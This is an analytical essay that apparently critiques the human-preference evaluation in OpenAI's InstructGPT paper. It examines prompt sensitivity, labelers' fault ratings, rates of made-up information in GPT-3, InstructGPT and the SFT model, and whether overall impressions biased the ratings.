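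The small model's advantage is real for customers who type plain requests. But the result is unusually sensitive to prompting, because a good prefix supplies much of what the small model had and GPT-3 lacked. Ouyang and colleagues write that the result holds even when GPT-3 has OpenAI's prefix, but again they don't give a direct win rate. GPT-3 had much more ability for a prompt to draw on, so a better prefix could plausibly have put it ahead.

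### Ratings of specific faults

The labelers' yes-or-no ratings of each output depend less on its general impression than win rates do. In these ratings, GPT-3 failed to attempt the right task more often than InstructGPT and broke explicit constraints more often. Length and polish can't easily explain these differences. If a user asks for two trends in a news story, another paragraph of the story is the wrong output however well it reads. Labelers can check whether an answer exceeds a two-paragraph limit by counting.

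The paper charts these two results, both overall and by model size, but it doesn't report how often these faults determined the outcome of the comparisons behind the 85% or the 71%. Labelers also found explicit constraints unrelated to safety in only 26% to 29% of the reward model's prompts.

The yes-or-no judgments also aren't independent of the preferences. The same labelers made both kinds of judgment about the same outputs, and the yes-or-no questions came directly below the overall 1-to-7 score. A labeler who had just given an output a 2 might have been quicker to find faults in it, much as Hosking's crowd workers marked irrelevant text as less factual.

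One result suggests that OpenAI's labelers judged made-up information separately from overall preference. According to OpenAI's announcement, on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, labelers found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs, 17% of InstructGPT's (21% in the paper) and 8% of the SFT model's. Yet labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the SFT model 73% of the time. If they had found fewer faults in the model they liked better, InstructGPT would have had the lowest rate.

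Labelers judged about 81% of GPT-3's outputs appropriate for a customer assistant, even though GPT-3 had the lowest win rate of all the models. Evidently they could dislike an output without marking every fault on the list.

The comparison with the SFT model gives more reason to doubt the labelers' preferences. OpenAI had told labelers to put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness on most tasks, but they preferred InstructGPT, which made up information twice as often as the SFT model. Only 11.8% of the test prompts were of the kind used to measure this, so InstructGPT may have won mainly on the others. The SFT model may also have written shorter answers, which had less room for made-up information, and labelers may have liked InstructGPT's fuller answers enough to overlook some errors.

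OpenAI could have used the ratings to recalculate the win rate for only the comparisons in which both models attempted the right task. That would have separated GPT-3's failures to answer from the quality of its answers. How much each contributed is the main uncertainty in both the 85% and the 71%. If different people had rated and ranked the outputs, a labeler's overall impression would have stayed out of the ratings, and a program could have checked simple constraints such as the number of paragraphs.
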